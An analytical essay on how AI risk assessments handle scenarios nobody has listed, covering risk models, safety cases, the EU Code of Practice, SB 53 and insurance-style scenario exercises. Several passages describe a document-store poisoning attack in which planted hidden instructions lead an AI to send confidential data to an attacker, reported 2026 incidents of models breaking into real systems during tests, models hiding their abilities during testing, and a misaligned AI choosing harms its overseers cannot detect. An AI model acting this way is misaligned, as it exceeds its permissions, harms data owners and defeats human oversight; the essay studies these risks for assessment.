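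The nine scenarios also don't divide up the risk cleanly. In one, a criminal steals passwords and sells them, and in another, a criminal buys passwords and uses them to steal data, so a single crime can involve both. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that stolen passwords can lead to many kinds of harm, which makes it hard to treat each model as a separate part of the risk. They had hoped to cover a good proportion of common and damaging attacks, but they often had to narrow a scenario so that they could estimate it. Covering much more of the total risk would take many more models.

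### Paths missing from inside a scenario

A list can also include a scenario but leave out some of the ways it could happen. Suppose an attacker can get into a company's network through a phishing email, which works 20% of the time, or a software flaw, which works 10% of the time. If the attacker tries both and the two attempts are independent, the chance of getting in is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$.

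Risk modellers can allow for other ways in by adding a "leak" term $\lambda$, the chance that the attacker succeeds by a path outside the model:

$$P = 1 - (1 - \lambda)\prod_j (1 - p_j)$$

The leak term $\lambda$ is a residual category for unlisted paths within a single scenario. If $\lambda$ is 15%, the chance of getting in rises from 28% to about 39%. In their methodology, Murray and colleagues acknowledge the term's importance and don't claim to have included every path, but they set it to zero for simplicity, which gives the unlisted paths zero probability.

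They also give a reason not to split steps too finely. An expert who estimates the chance that a spy agency gets into a network "somehow" may allow for methods the modeller hasn't listed. If the modeller instead asks separate questions about phishing and software flaws, the answers will leave those other methods out. In experiments on support theory, however, splitting an event tended to raise people's estimates, so it is hard to predict whether a more detailed model will give a higher or lower figure.

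### An index of what an AI system is and does

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, object to the habit of assessing the same familiar risks. They want assessors to go through an index of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows, such as biochemistry.
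- Affordances are the inputs and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- Impact domains are where harm occurs, such as people's privacy or the power grid.

Each category branches through four further levels to individual hazards. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level for the system, and ask what harm that would make possible if everything else stayed the same. They look for harm the system could cause by doing something well, such as deceiving people, or by doing something badly. They also consider pairs of aspects.

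An aspect such as "biochemistry knowledge" is not a scenario because it has no initiating event or end state. The same was true of "health care" in the Kosovo study. Even a hazard at the bottom of the index, such as an AI-induced failure of the power grid, may be only an end state. Wisakanto and colleagues add the missing parts in a second stage, in which assessors trace a pathway forwards from the system or backwards from a harm.

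One of their examples is an AI system that consults a store of documents before it acts. The relevant aspect is its ability to take in outside documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the store. Later, during an ordinary task, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. The pathway ends in the privacy and security impact domain. This is a proper risk scenario, and an assessor could find it by starting from either the aspect or the impact domain.

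Wisakanto and colleagues let the aspects overlap on purpose, for much the same reason that overlap is useful in an HHM, so the aspects don't form a partition. Overlap is also unavoidable in their scheme, because a complete pathway starts from a capability, a piece of knowledge or an affordance and ends in an impact domain. The planted document therefore belongs under at least two aspects. Adding up the risk under every aspect would give at least twice the total. An assessor could avoid this by adding up risk only under the impact domains and assigning each pathway to the first domain it harms.

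Wisakanto and colleagues aim to cover the upper levels of the index comprehensively, but say that the hazards at the lower levels are only illustrations. Assessors have to add their own hazards, using incident reports, catalogues and brainstorming. The upper levels are easy to cover, since any harm from an AI system must involve something it can do and someone or something it affects, but whether an assessor thinks of the planted document depends on the lower levels.

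Combinations of aspects are also hard to cover, because an index with 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Wisakanto and colleagues describe an attack that requires advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. Any two of these would not be enough, so an assessor who checked only pairs could miss the attack. For larger combinations, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest relying on known and imagined threats instead of checking them all, which brings back some of the dependence on familiar scenarios that the index was meant to reduce.

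They knowingly choose breadth over depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. In their methodology, Murray and colleagues call the result systematic but potentially overwhelming. The index is clearly better for finding scenarios than a filter based on history, because it can include dangers that have never occurred. It is less helpful for deciding which of the many scenarios deserve a detailed estimate.

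### Catalogues, pathways and networks

Another way to get scenarios is to collect risks that others have already named. The largest such effort is the AI Risk Repository, a database and classification that Slattery and others compiled from earlier lists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the repository contains a large number of very different risks and many overlapping entries. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of coverage, since ten descriptions of AI-written phishing emails cover the same risk as one.

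Comparing the source lists could roughly indicate how many risks are missing, as with the two hazard lists for the warfarin service. But people who write lists of AI risks tend to read one another's work, so a capture-recapture estimate would probably be too low. An entry such as "misinformation" also needs a cause and an outcome before it becomes a scenario.

Chin's 2025 framework for catastrophic AI risks adds some of this structure. According to Touzet and colleagues, it first describes a risk along seven dimensions, including intent and reach, and then maps the steps from the hazard to the harm. The dimensions can prompt an analyst to consider, for example, an accidental version of a deliberate attack, but they help less with a danger nobody has named.

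In a separate 2026 proposal, Jackson and others start from a threshold for unacceptable harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks, then build a Bayesian network of the factors, including defences, that determine whether a threat crosses it. As with the Belgian waste repository, the network covers only combinations of the factors the analyst chose.

A Bayesian network can include defences more easily than a chain of attack steps can. But the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so it needs an extension to represent a company strengthening its defences after an attack and the attacker changing tactics in response. The number of probabilities to estimate also grows quickly. If a factor depends on ten others with two states each, an expert has to consider 1,024 cases for that factor alone.

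### Do the listed scenarios give a lower bound?

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They report that no objective criterion exists for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack methods. It is harder still to achieve for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there are no past cases to compare them with.

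Tosoni and colleagues' test for nuclear waste checks whether the remaining uncertainty could change the decision. It could in principle provide such a criterion, but it requires an agreed limit on risk and an upper bound that allows for scenarios outside the list. AI risk modellers generally have neither.

The paper suggests that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they leave scenarios out. A lower bound can be enough to show that a danger is serious or to compare countermeasures, but it can't show that a system is safe. However, leaving scenarios out does not by itself make an estimate too low.

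Let $R$ be the true risk and $u$ the part that comes from unlisted scenarios. Let $d$ be the amount the list counts more than once, and $e$ the net amount by which it overestimates its own scenarios. The calculated total is

$$L = R - u + d + e$$

It is a lower bound only if $d + e \le u$. An analyst who doesn't know $u$ can guarantee this only by making sure that the scenarios don't overlap and that their risks aren't overestimated.

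Suppose a group of hospitals lists three kinds of cyberattack: "stolen passwords", "ransomware" and "invoice fraud". The table shows the average yearly loss in millions of dollars. (The figures are only illustrative.)

| What happens | True loss | Loss on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware after a password theft | 4 | 8 |
| Ransomware through a software flaw | 2 | 2 |
| Invoice fraud | 1 | 1 |
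| Attack through a supplier's AI agent | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 11 |

The list omits nearly a third of the risk, but its total is still too high because it counts ransomware after a password theft twice, under "stolen passwords" and under "ransomware". Counting it once lowers the total from 11 million to 7 million, which is a lower bound on the risk. But if the hospitals had also estimated invoice fraud at 5 million instead of 1 million, the total would still be 11 million after this correction, which is too high.

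The largest line is a lower bound on the total risk however much the lines overlap, because the total can't be smaller than the risk of any single line. For the hospitals, the largest line is ransomware, at 6 million. This bound is reliable only if the 6 million is not an overestimate.

Overestimation is a realistic concern in the nine cyber models. In the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts were closer to the truth, the human estimate is far too high, and the risk from a few omitted scenarios might not offset the error. The cyber report by Murray and colleagues also leaves out how defenders would respond, for example by using AI themselves, and this omission could make the estimates too high.

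Other errors push the estimates down. Murray and colleagues warn in both papers that their method handles rare, extremely costly attacks poorly, and in the methodology paper they expect this to make the total too low. Jackson and colleagues add that most models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. An attacker who succeeds at one step with its help is therefore more likely to succeed at the next. Jackson and colleagues also write that ignoring interactions can make estimates too low or too high. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors, so "incomplete estimate" would be a safer description than "lower bound".

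A list of attacks can give a true lower bound on the damage and still overstate the relative uplift from AI. Suppose AI raises losses from the listed attacks from $10 million to $20 million, and losses from unlisted attacks from $30 million to $33 million. Listed losses double, but total losses rise from $40 million to $53 million, or by about a third. Such overstatement is especially likely when the list is limited to attacks where AI is expected to help.

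Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models and say that agreement between them should increase confidence. This is reasonable for errors that differ between models. But Jackson and colleagues also discuss building models from shared parts, such as a common list of attack steps, to save work and make results comparable. These models would share any omission in the list, so their agreement would be no evidence that the list is complete.

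### "All key hazards have been identified"

AI companies have begun to use safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case breaks its main claim down into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Writing one also involves looking for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail.

Touzet and colleagues explain that someone who builds scenarios tries to follow every way harm could arise, whereas someone who writes a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed for a credible argument that the system is safe. A defeater can reveal a new scenario, but only one that threatens the argument as written. Safety cases also often replace an untestable claim with a related one that can be tested. For example, "this AI can't help a criminal break into a hospital's network" might become "this AI fails these 40 test problems",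 although a criminal may need skills that the problems don't test.

They also cite a warning by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that a convincing argument can hide a set of failures nobody has examined. Leveson thinks people writing safety cases would do better to try to show that the system is unsafe. Wisakanto and colleagues make the related point that defining the system's use too narrowly can make a safety case manageable, but puts some risks out of scope before the argument begins.

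Touzet and colleagues think safety cases and risk models can work together. A safety case might include the claim that "all key hazards have been identified and estimated", with a risk model as part of the evidence. The model is good evidence that the hazards in it have been estimated, but poor evidence that no key hazard is missing. It contains only the hazards its makers identified, so it would look just as complete if they had missed one. For instance, the nine cyber models could support a claim about those nine scenarios, but not the claim that attacks on transport are unimportant.

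To support the word "all", the authors would first have to say what makes a hazard "key", for example an expected loss above 100 million dollars a year. They would also need:

- the full set of combinations or aspects they started from, with the reason for each exclusion;
- an upper limit on the combined risk of everything they excluded;
- a search by people who hadn't seen the list, using a different method;
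- a comparison with incidents that happened after the list was finished.

A reviewer could then treat "an unlisted hazard exceeds the threshold" as a defeater and judge how thoroughly anyone had searched for such a hazard. This evidence would justify the claim that several independent searches had found no other key hazard, but no search of this kind can establish that none exists.

A safety case can cover attacks that nobody has listed if it shows that the AI system lacks an ability every serious attack requires. Showing that the ability is absent is difficult because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, a failed attempt to bring out an ability doesn't prove that the system lacks it. The safety case must also show that every serious attack requires the ability, which would be false if even one unlisted serious attack could work without it.

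## What is done about AI risks that are not on the list?

Some rules for AI companies only list the risks to assess, while others, such as the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, also require companies to look for more. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts whom the European Commission appointed, led the drafting of that chapter.

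Companies that sign must always assess four risks:

- A model helps someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident.
- People lose the ability to direct, change or shut down a model.
- A model helps someone carry out large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- A model helps someone manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers.

### The search for other risks

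Each company must then compile a list of further risks. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also consider past incidents, near misses, information about similar models, and warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Next, the company examines the risks on its list using 37 possible sources of risk, such as the ability to plan far ahead, a tendency to collude with other models, and access to tools. Finally, it keeps the risks that are "systemic", meaning those that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code broadens companies' existing practice.

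"Risks to society as a whole" could include almost any serious harm, so the five types work much like an "other" category. The 37 sources, like the index of aspects that Wisakanto and colleagues propose, are more useful for finding particular dangers. In the last step, however, a company could drop a serious danger it had already identified because older models pose it too.

The company must develop "appropriate" scenarios for every risk it keeps, and it decides how many to develop and how detailed to make them. It must then use state-of-the-art methods to model how the harm could come about. The Code has no test for whether the scenarios cover most of the risk. Companies must also describe how they intend the model to behave, which is a success scenario in Kaplan's sense, but they don't have to derive risk scenarios from that description.

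Other duties could reveal unlisted scenarios. Companies must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and monitor their models after release. But both duties apply to each risk the company has already identified, so they are best suited to finding new paths to a listed harm. Someone testing a model's hacking skills might still notice an unrelated danger, and the company would then have to consider it in its next search.

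The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The second allowance is close to what Benjamin and colleagues do for spacecraft. If a company's past estimates turned out to be half the true risk on average, it could double its new ones, but this works only for risks that have an estimate. The company must also decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. It could include an allowance for unidentified risks in that decision, but the Code does not clearly require one.

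Gaps can also pass from one model to the next. A company has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. If nobody thought of a scenario for the reference model, the company will probably miss it again. A model can serve as the reference without going through the full process if it came out before the Code and there are no other grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable.

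### Enforcement in 2026

The Code seems to have kept its structure in 2026. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on October 28, interprets the same three measures on responsibility from the 2025 text. The main change was in enforcement. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

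Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. If it doesn't, companies could leave such scenarios out of the assessments they must give the EU, even though they are now widely known, just as Japan's required reactor assessments left out tsunamis.

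In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter warning EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. This is a particular problem for unlisted risks, because a regulator can check a company's work on the risks it reported but has to do its own search to find those the company missed.

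The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office to do some of this work. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they recommend updating the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and setting up a foresight unit. They warn that nobody at the AI Office is assigned to follow the latest advances in AI and work out what they mean for the office's work.

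### California and the companies' own frameworks

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on a fixed list. It covers the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total.

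SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, so it is clearer than the AI Act about harm before release. Developers must also review their safety frameworks every year and report critical incidents to the state. But the definition of a critical incident depends partly on the same list of risks, so a company may not have to report an early warning of a new kind of danger.

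Companies' own frameworks have similar lists. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three areas: biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A second list contains areas that need more research, including models that hide their abilities during tests. OpenAI can use this second list for dangers it cannot yet measure, but only if someone already suspects them. In July 2026, OpenAI also explained how its safety work lines up with the EU Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

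Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 starts from severe harms, identifies the abilities a model would need to cause them, and sets warning levels for those abilities. This is a sensible way to decide what to test, but it works only for harms that Google DeepMind has foreseen.

| Document | Named risks | What might catch an unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Duty to search for others; open-ended testing; monitoring; incident reports; safety margin |
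| SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Yearly review; incident reports |
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, self-improvement | List of areas for research |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | New warning levels as research develops |

None of the four requires a probability for the risks that remain unidentified. The EU Code comes closest to having a residual category because it requires companies to search for risks, but a company can complete the search without estimating what it missed.

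### Scenario writers and insurance underwriters

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to move AI catastrophes from the unidentified remainder onto the list and put numbers on them. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An unimagined event may later be imagined, and an event of either kind may happen, but no event can move in the other direction.

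The idea comes partly from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed fictional attacks. One is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and its description gives the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. *Dark Speculation* suggests doing this regularly for AI, in rounds:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who acts, what they do and where a different action would have prevented it.
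2. A separate group of underwriters, whose profession is pricing risk, estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts again.

The mathematical model describes each type of risk $k$ by a running balance that falls when damage occurs:

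$$X_k(t) = \alpha_k t + \sigma_k w(t) - \sum_{n=1}^{N_k(t)} Z_{k,n}$$

The first term is a steady trend and the second a random fluctuation. The sum subtracts the damage $Z_{k,n}$ from each catastrophe, and $N_k(t)$ is the number of catastrophes up to time $t$. They arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda_k$ a year and do average damage $\xi_k$, so the expected damage from catastrophes is $\lambda_k \xi_k$ a year. The total risk is the sum of the observed, imagined and unimagined parts:

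$$X_{\text{total}} = X_{\text{observed}} + X_{\text{imagined}} + X_{\text{unimagined}}$$

For observed catastrophes, the estimated rate is the number of events divided by the number of years. For imagined ones, the underwriters supply $\hat\lambda_k$ and $\hat\xi_k$. The combined estimate adds up $\hat\lambda_k \hat\xi_k$ over both groups and leaves out unimagined catastrophes.

Suppose that large AI-enabled frauds have happened six times in three years, and that the writers have imagined two other catastrophes. (All the figures are only illustrative.)

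| Catastrophe | Status | Events a year | Damage per event (million dollars) | Expected damage a year (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fraud | Observed | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Faulty update stops AI agents in many hospitals | Imagined | 0.02 | 3,000 | 60 |
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Imagined | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Total | | | | 260 |

An analyst who uses only history will report 100 million dollars a year. *Dark Speculation* also allows for an analyst who would have noticed each imagined risk anyway with probability $\pi_k$. Compared with the combined estimate, this analyst's average error is

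$$\sum_k (\pi_k - 1)\,\hat\lambda_k \hat\xi_k$$

where the sum covers the imagined risks. If $\pi_k$ is 0.25 for both, the error is $-0.75 \times 160$, or 120 million dollars too low.

The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. If each event does exactly the damage in the table, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about 71 million dollars for the frauds alone, but about 1.1 billion when the imagined catastrophes are included. This difference matters to an insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve. In the model, speculation helps most in the early rounds, because analysts who don't take part gradually get better at noticing such risks themselves.

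### What the improvement depends on

The error formula compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' estimate, not with the true risk. Adding any positive number to the historical total makes that total look too low, so the formula alone can't show that speculation brings an estimate closer to the truth.

To see when it does, let $a$ be the true expected damage from the imagined catastrophes and $b$ the underwriters' estimate. If the historical part is accurate, leaving these catastrophes out gives an error of $a$, and including them gives an error of $|b - a|$. Including them is therefore better only if

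$$0 < b < 2a$$

In the example, $b$ is 160 million dollars. If $a$ is also 160 million, speculation removes the error. But if $a$ is only 20 million, the combined estimate is 140 million too high, while the historical one is 20 million too low. Counting unimagined stories, with expected damage $u$, relaxes the condition to $b < 2(a+u)$. An overestimate for known stories can then happen to offset the damage left out for unimagined ones, but nobody could tell how much of the overestimate was needed.

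*Dark Speculation* partly allows for mistakes by adding random errors to the underwriters' damage figures, but it assumes that these errors average out to zero. There is little reason to expect errors in the probabilities to do the same. The insurers in the terrorism exercise mainly estimate losses from an attack they are told to assume, which is much easier than estimating how often such an attack will happen. The insurance precedent is therefore good evidence only that underwriters can estimate damage, which is half of their task.

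The underwriters have to estimate the probability of a class of scenarios, such as radioactive bombs in large American cities, rather than a single detailed story, because the chance of a bomb with exactly that much caesium on exactly that corner is practically zero. Somebody has to define that class. If the next story is set in Chicago, it falls in the same class, and adding a second estimate would count the risk twice. *Dark Speculation* notes that classes must not overlap if analysts want to add up the estimates, but its rounds include no step for separating the classes.

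The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently and that nobody forgets a scenario. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new technique, and that damage to a power grid could spread to transport and finance.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is a good idea even if these assumptions fail. Underwriters who didn't invent a frightening story are freer to give it a very low probability. But if they are as anxious as the writers, they may exaggerate the risk, which could lead a regulator to ban a useful system. *Dark Speculation* doesn't report a trial of the whole procedure, and suggests that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

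The procedure gives no estimate for the unimagined part. *Dark Speculation* sets this part aside when comparing the two analysts because neither can detect it, but warns that the analyst who speculates may become overconfident and underestimate it. This warning fits the car experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, in which people who read an incomplete list added too little to "other". The stopping rule doesn't solve the problem either, because the agency stops when another round would cost more than it is worth, and important scenarios could still be missing at that point.

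An agency could roughly estimate how much its writers have yet to imagine by applying the Good-Turing estimate to their stories. If 40 writers each write one story alone, and 10 kinds of catastrophe appear in only one story, the next story has about a 25% chance of containing a new kind. That would be a good reason to collect more stories. But the estimate concerns what people write rather than what happens, and it leaves out anything that none of the writers could imagine.

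### Counting surprises in incident records

Records of real incidents could in principle show how often new kinds of AI failure occur, but public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news stories. Journalists are more likely to report a strange new failure than a familiar one, which makes surprises look too common. Failures inside companies may never reach the news, so these collections miss some surprises. The Good-Turing estimate also requires the total number of incidents, and in November 2026 even the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many they had had.

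Six incidents from 2026 show how little such data can settle: the four that Anthropic found in its own tests, the one that OpenAI disclosed in July and the one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August.

| Way of sorting the six incidents | Size of each group | Types seen once | Estimated chance that the next is a new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| By outcome: a model takes unauthorised action outside a test | 6 | 0 | 0% |
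| By first failed condition: isolation, or staying within the task | 5 and 1 | 1 | 17% |
| By remedy: check connections, find software flaws, or limit the task | 4, 1 and 1 | 2 | 33% |

With only six observations, the worst-case typical error is about 32 percentage points, so the data can't distinguish between these answers. Anthropic's incidents may also not be independent. If they count as one incident because they had a common cause, the last row has three incidents and three types, each seen once, and the estimate is 100%.

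Comparing the incidents with a list from before they happened has a similar problem. The open letter to EU leaders describes such incidents as loss of control, one of the four risks the Code named in 2025. At that level of detail, none of them was a surprise, but Anthropic had not anticipated its own incidents in its tests. A list of four broad risks can match the incidents every year without helping anyone prevent the next one.

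The EU Code could eventually produce better data. Companies must report the chain of events behind each serious incident, its causes and any related pattern of near misses, and keep the documentation for at least five years. If the AI Office sorted these reports into types it had fixed in advance, it could estimate how often new types appear. The estimate would still leave out incidents that companies never notice.

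### Why the list goes out of date

Even a good record of past surprises may be a poor guide to future ones. A nuclear plant can run for decades with much the same design, so a record of 1,000 reactor-years covers roughly the same kind of machine. But an AI model can gain new abilities through further training, better tools or more computing time for each task. Developers also replace models quickly, so a long record may mostly cover models that are no longer in use.

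New AI abilities also make new risk scenarios possible. In *Dark Speculation*, each round moves one scenario from the unimagined group to the imagined group. But if writers add 12 scenarios a year to the list while progress in AI creates 15 new ones, the unimagined group grows by three a year even though the list gets longer.

Adversaries also make past frequencies less reliable. Suppose 90 criminals use a listed method and 10 use an unlisted one. If a company blocks the listed method and 30 of the 90 switch to the unlisted one, 40 criminals will then be using it. An estimate based on the old record would be 10, a quarter of the true number.

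*Dark Speculation* adds that a misaligned AI system might prefer harmful actions that people have not imagined and are not prepared to detect. Publishing every story could help such a system avoid the safeguards, so the paper suggests keeping some stories private. But one of the main reasons to publish the list is to let outsiders notice what is missing, and secrecy makes that harder.

Models are also used in settings that nobody tested. The people who connect a model to a hospital's records or a company's payment system may not work for its developer or know which conditions the developer assumed in testing. The EU Code asks developers to consider such uses, "as reasonably foreseeable", so it doesn't cover uses that nobody foresees.

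### How far can monitoring replace foresight?

A company may not need to foresee every scenario if it can notice trouble early and respond. At a meeting with companies in July 2026, the AI Office explained how studying the way people use a released model can add to the tests done before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The EU Code requires companies to update the risk report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. They must also reassess the risks before releasing a significant change.

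Frequent reassessment can greatly reduce the number of missing scenarios. Suppose that two new scenarios become possible every month and each reassessment finds them all. If the company reassesses every six months, the number of missing scenarios rises to 12 before each reassessment and averages six. If it reassesses every month, the number rises to two and averages one. But if one in ten new scenarios is of a kind that reassessment can't find, 2.4 of these accumulate every year, however often the company reassesses.

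Developers also have an advantage over reactor operators because they can restrict or withdraw a model within hours if it runs on their own servers. They can't do this for a model that people have downloaded. Somebody also has to notice the problem first, which took Anthropic about six months in its earliest known incident. New models may also be getting technically harder to monitor. Uuk says the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports of this.

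Monitoring works best for dangers that cause small incidents before large ones. If a model occasionally enters the wrong computer during a test, its developer has time to correct the problem before the model does something worse. Even a report within two days, the Code's shortest deadline, would come too late to prevent a catastrophe that is the first sign of an unlisted scenario.
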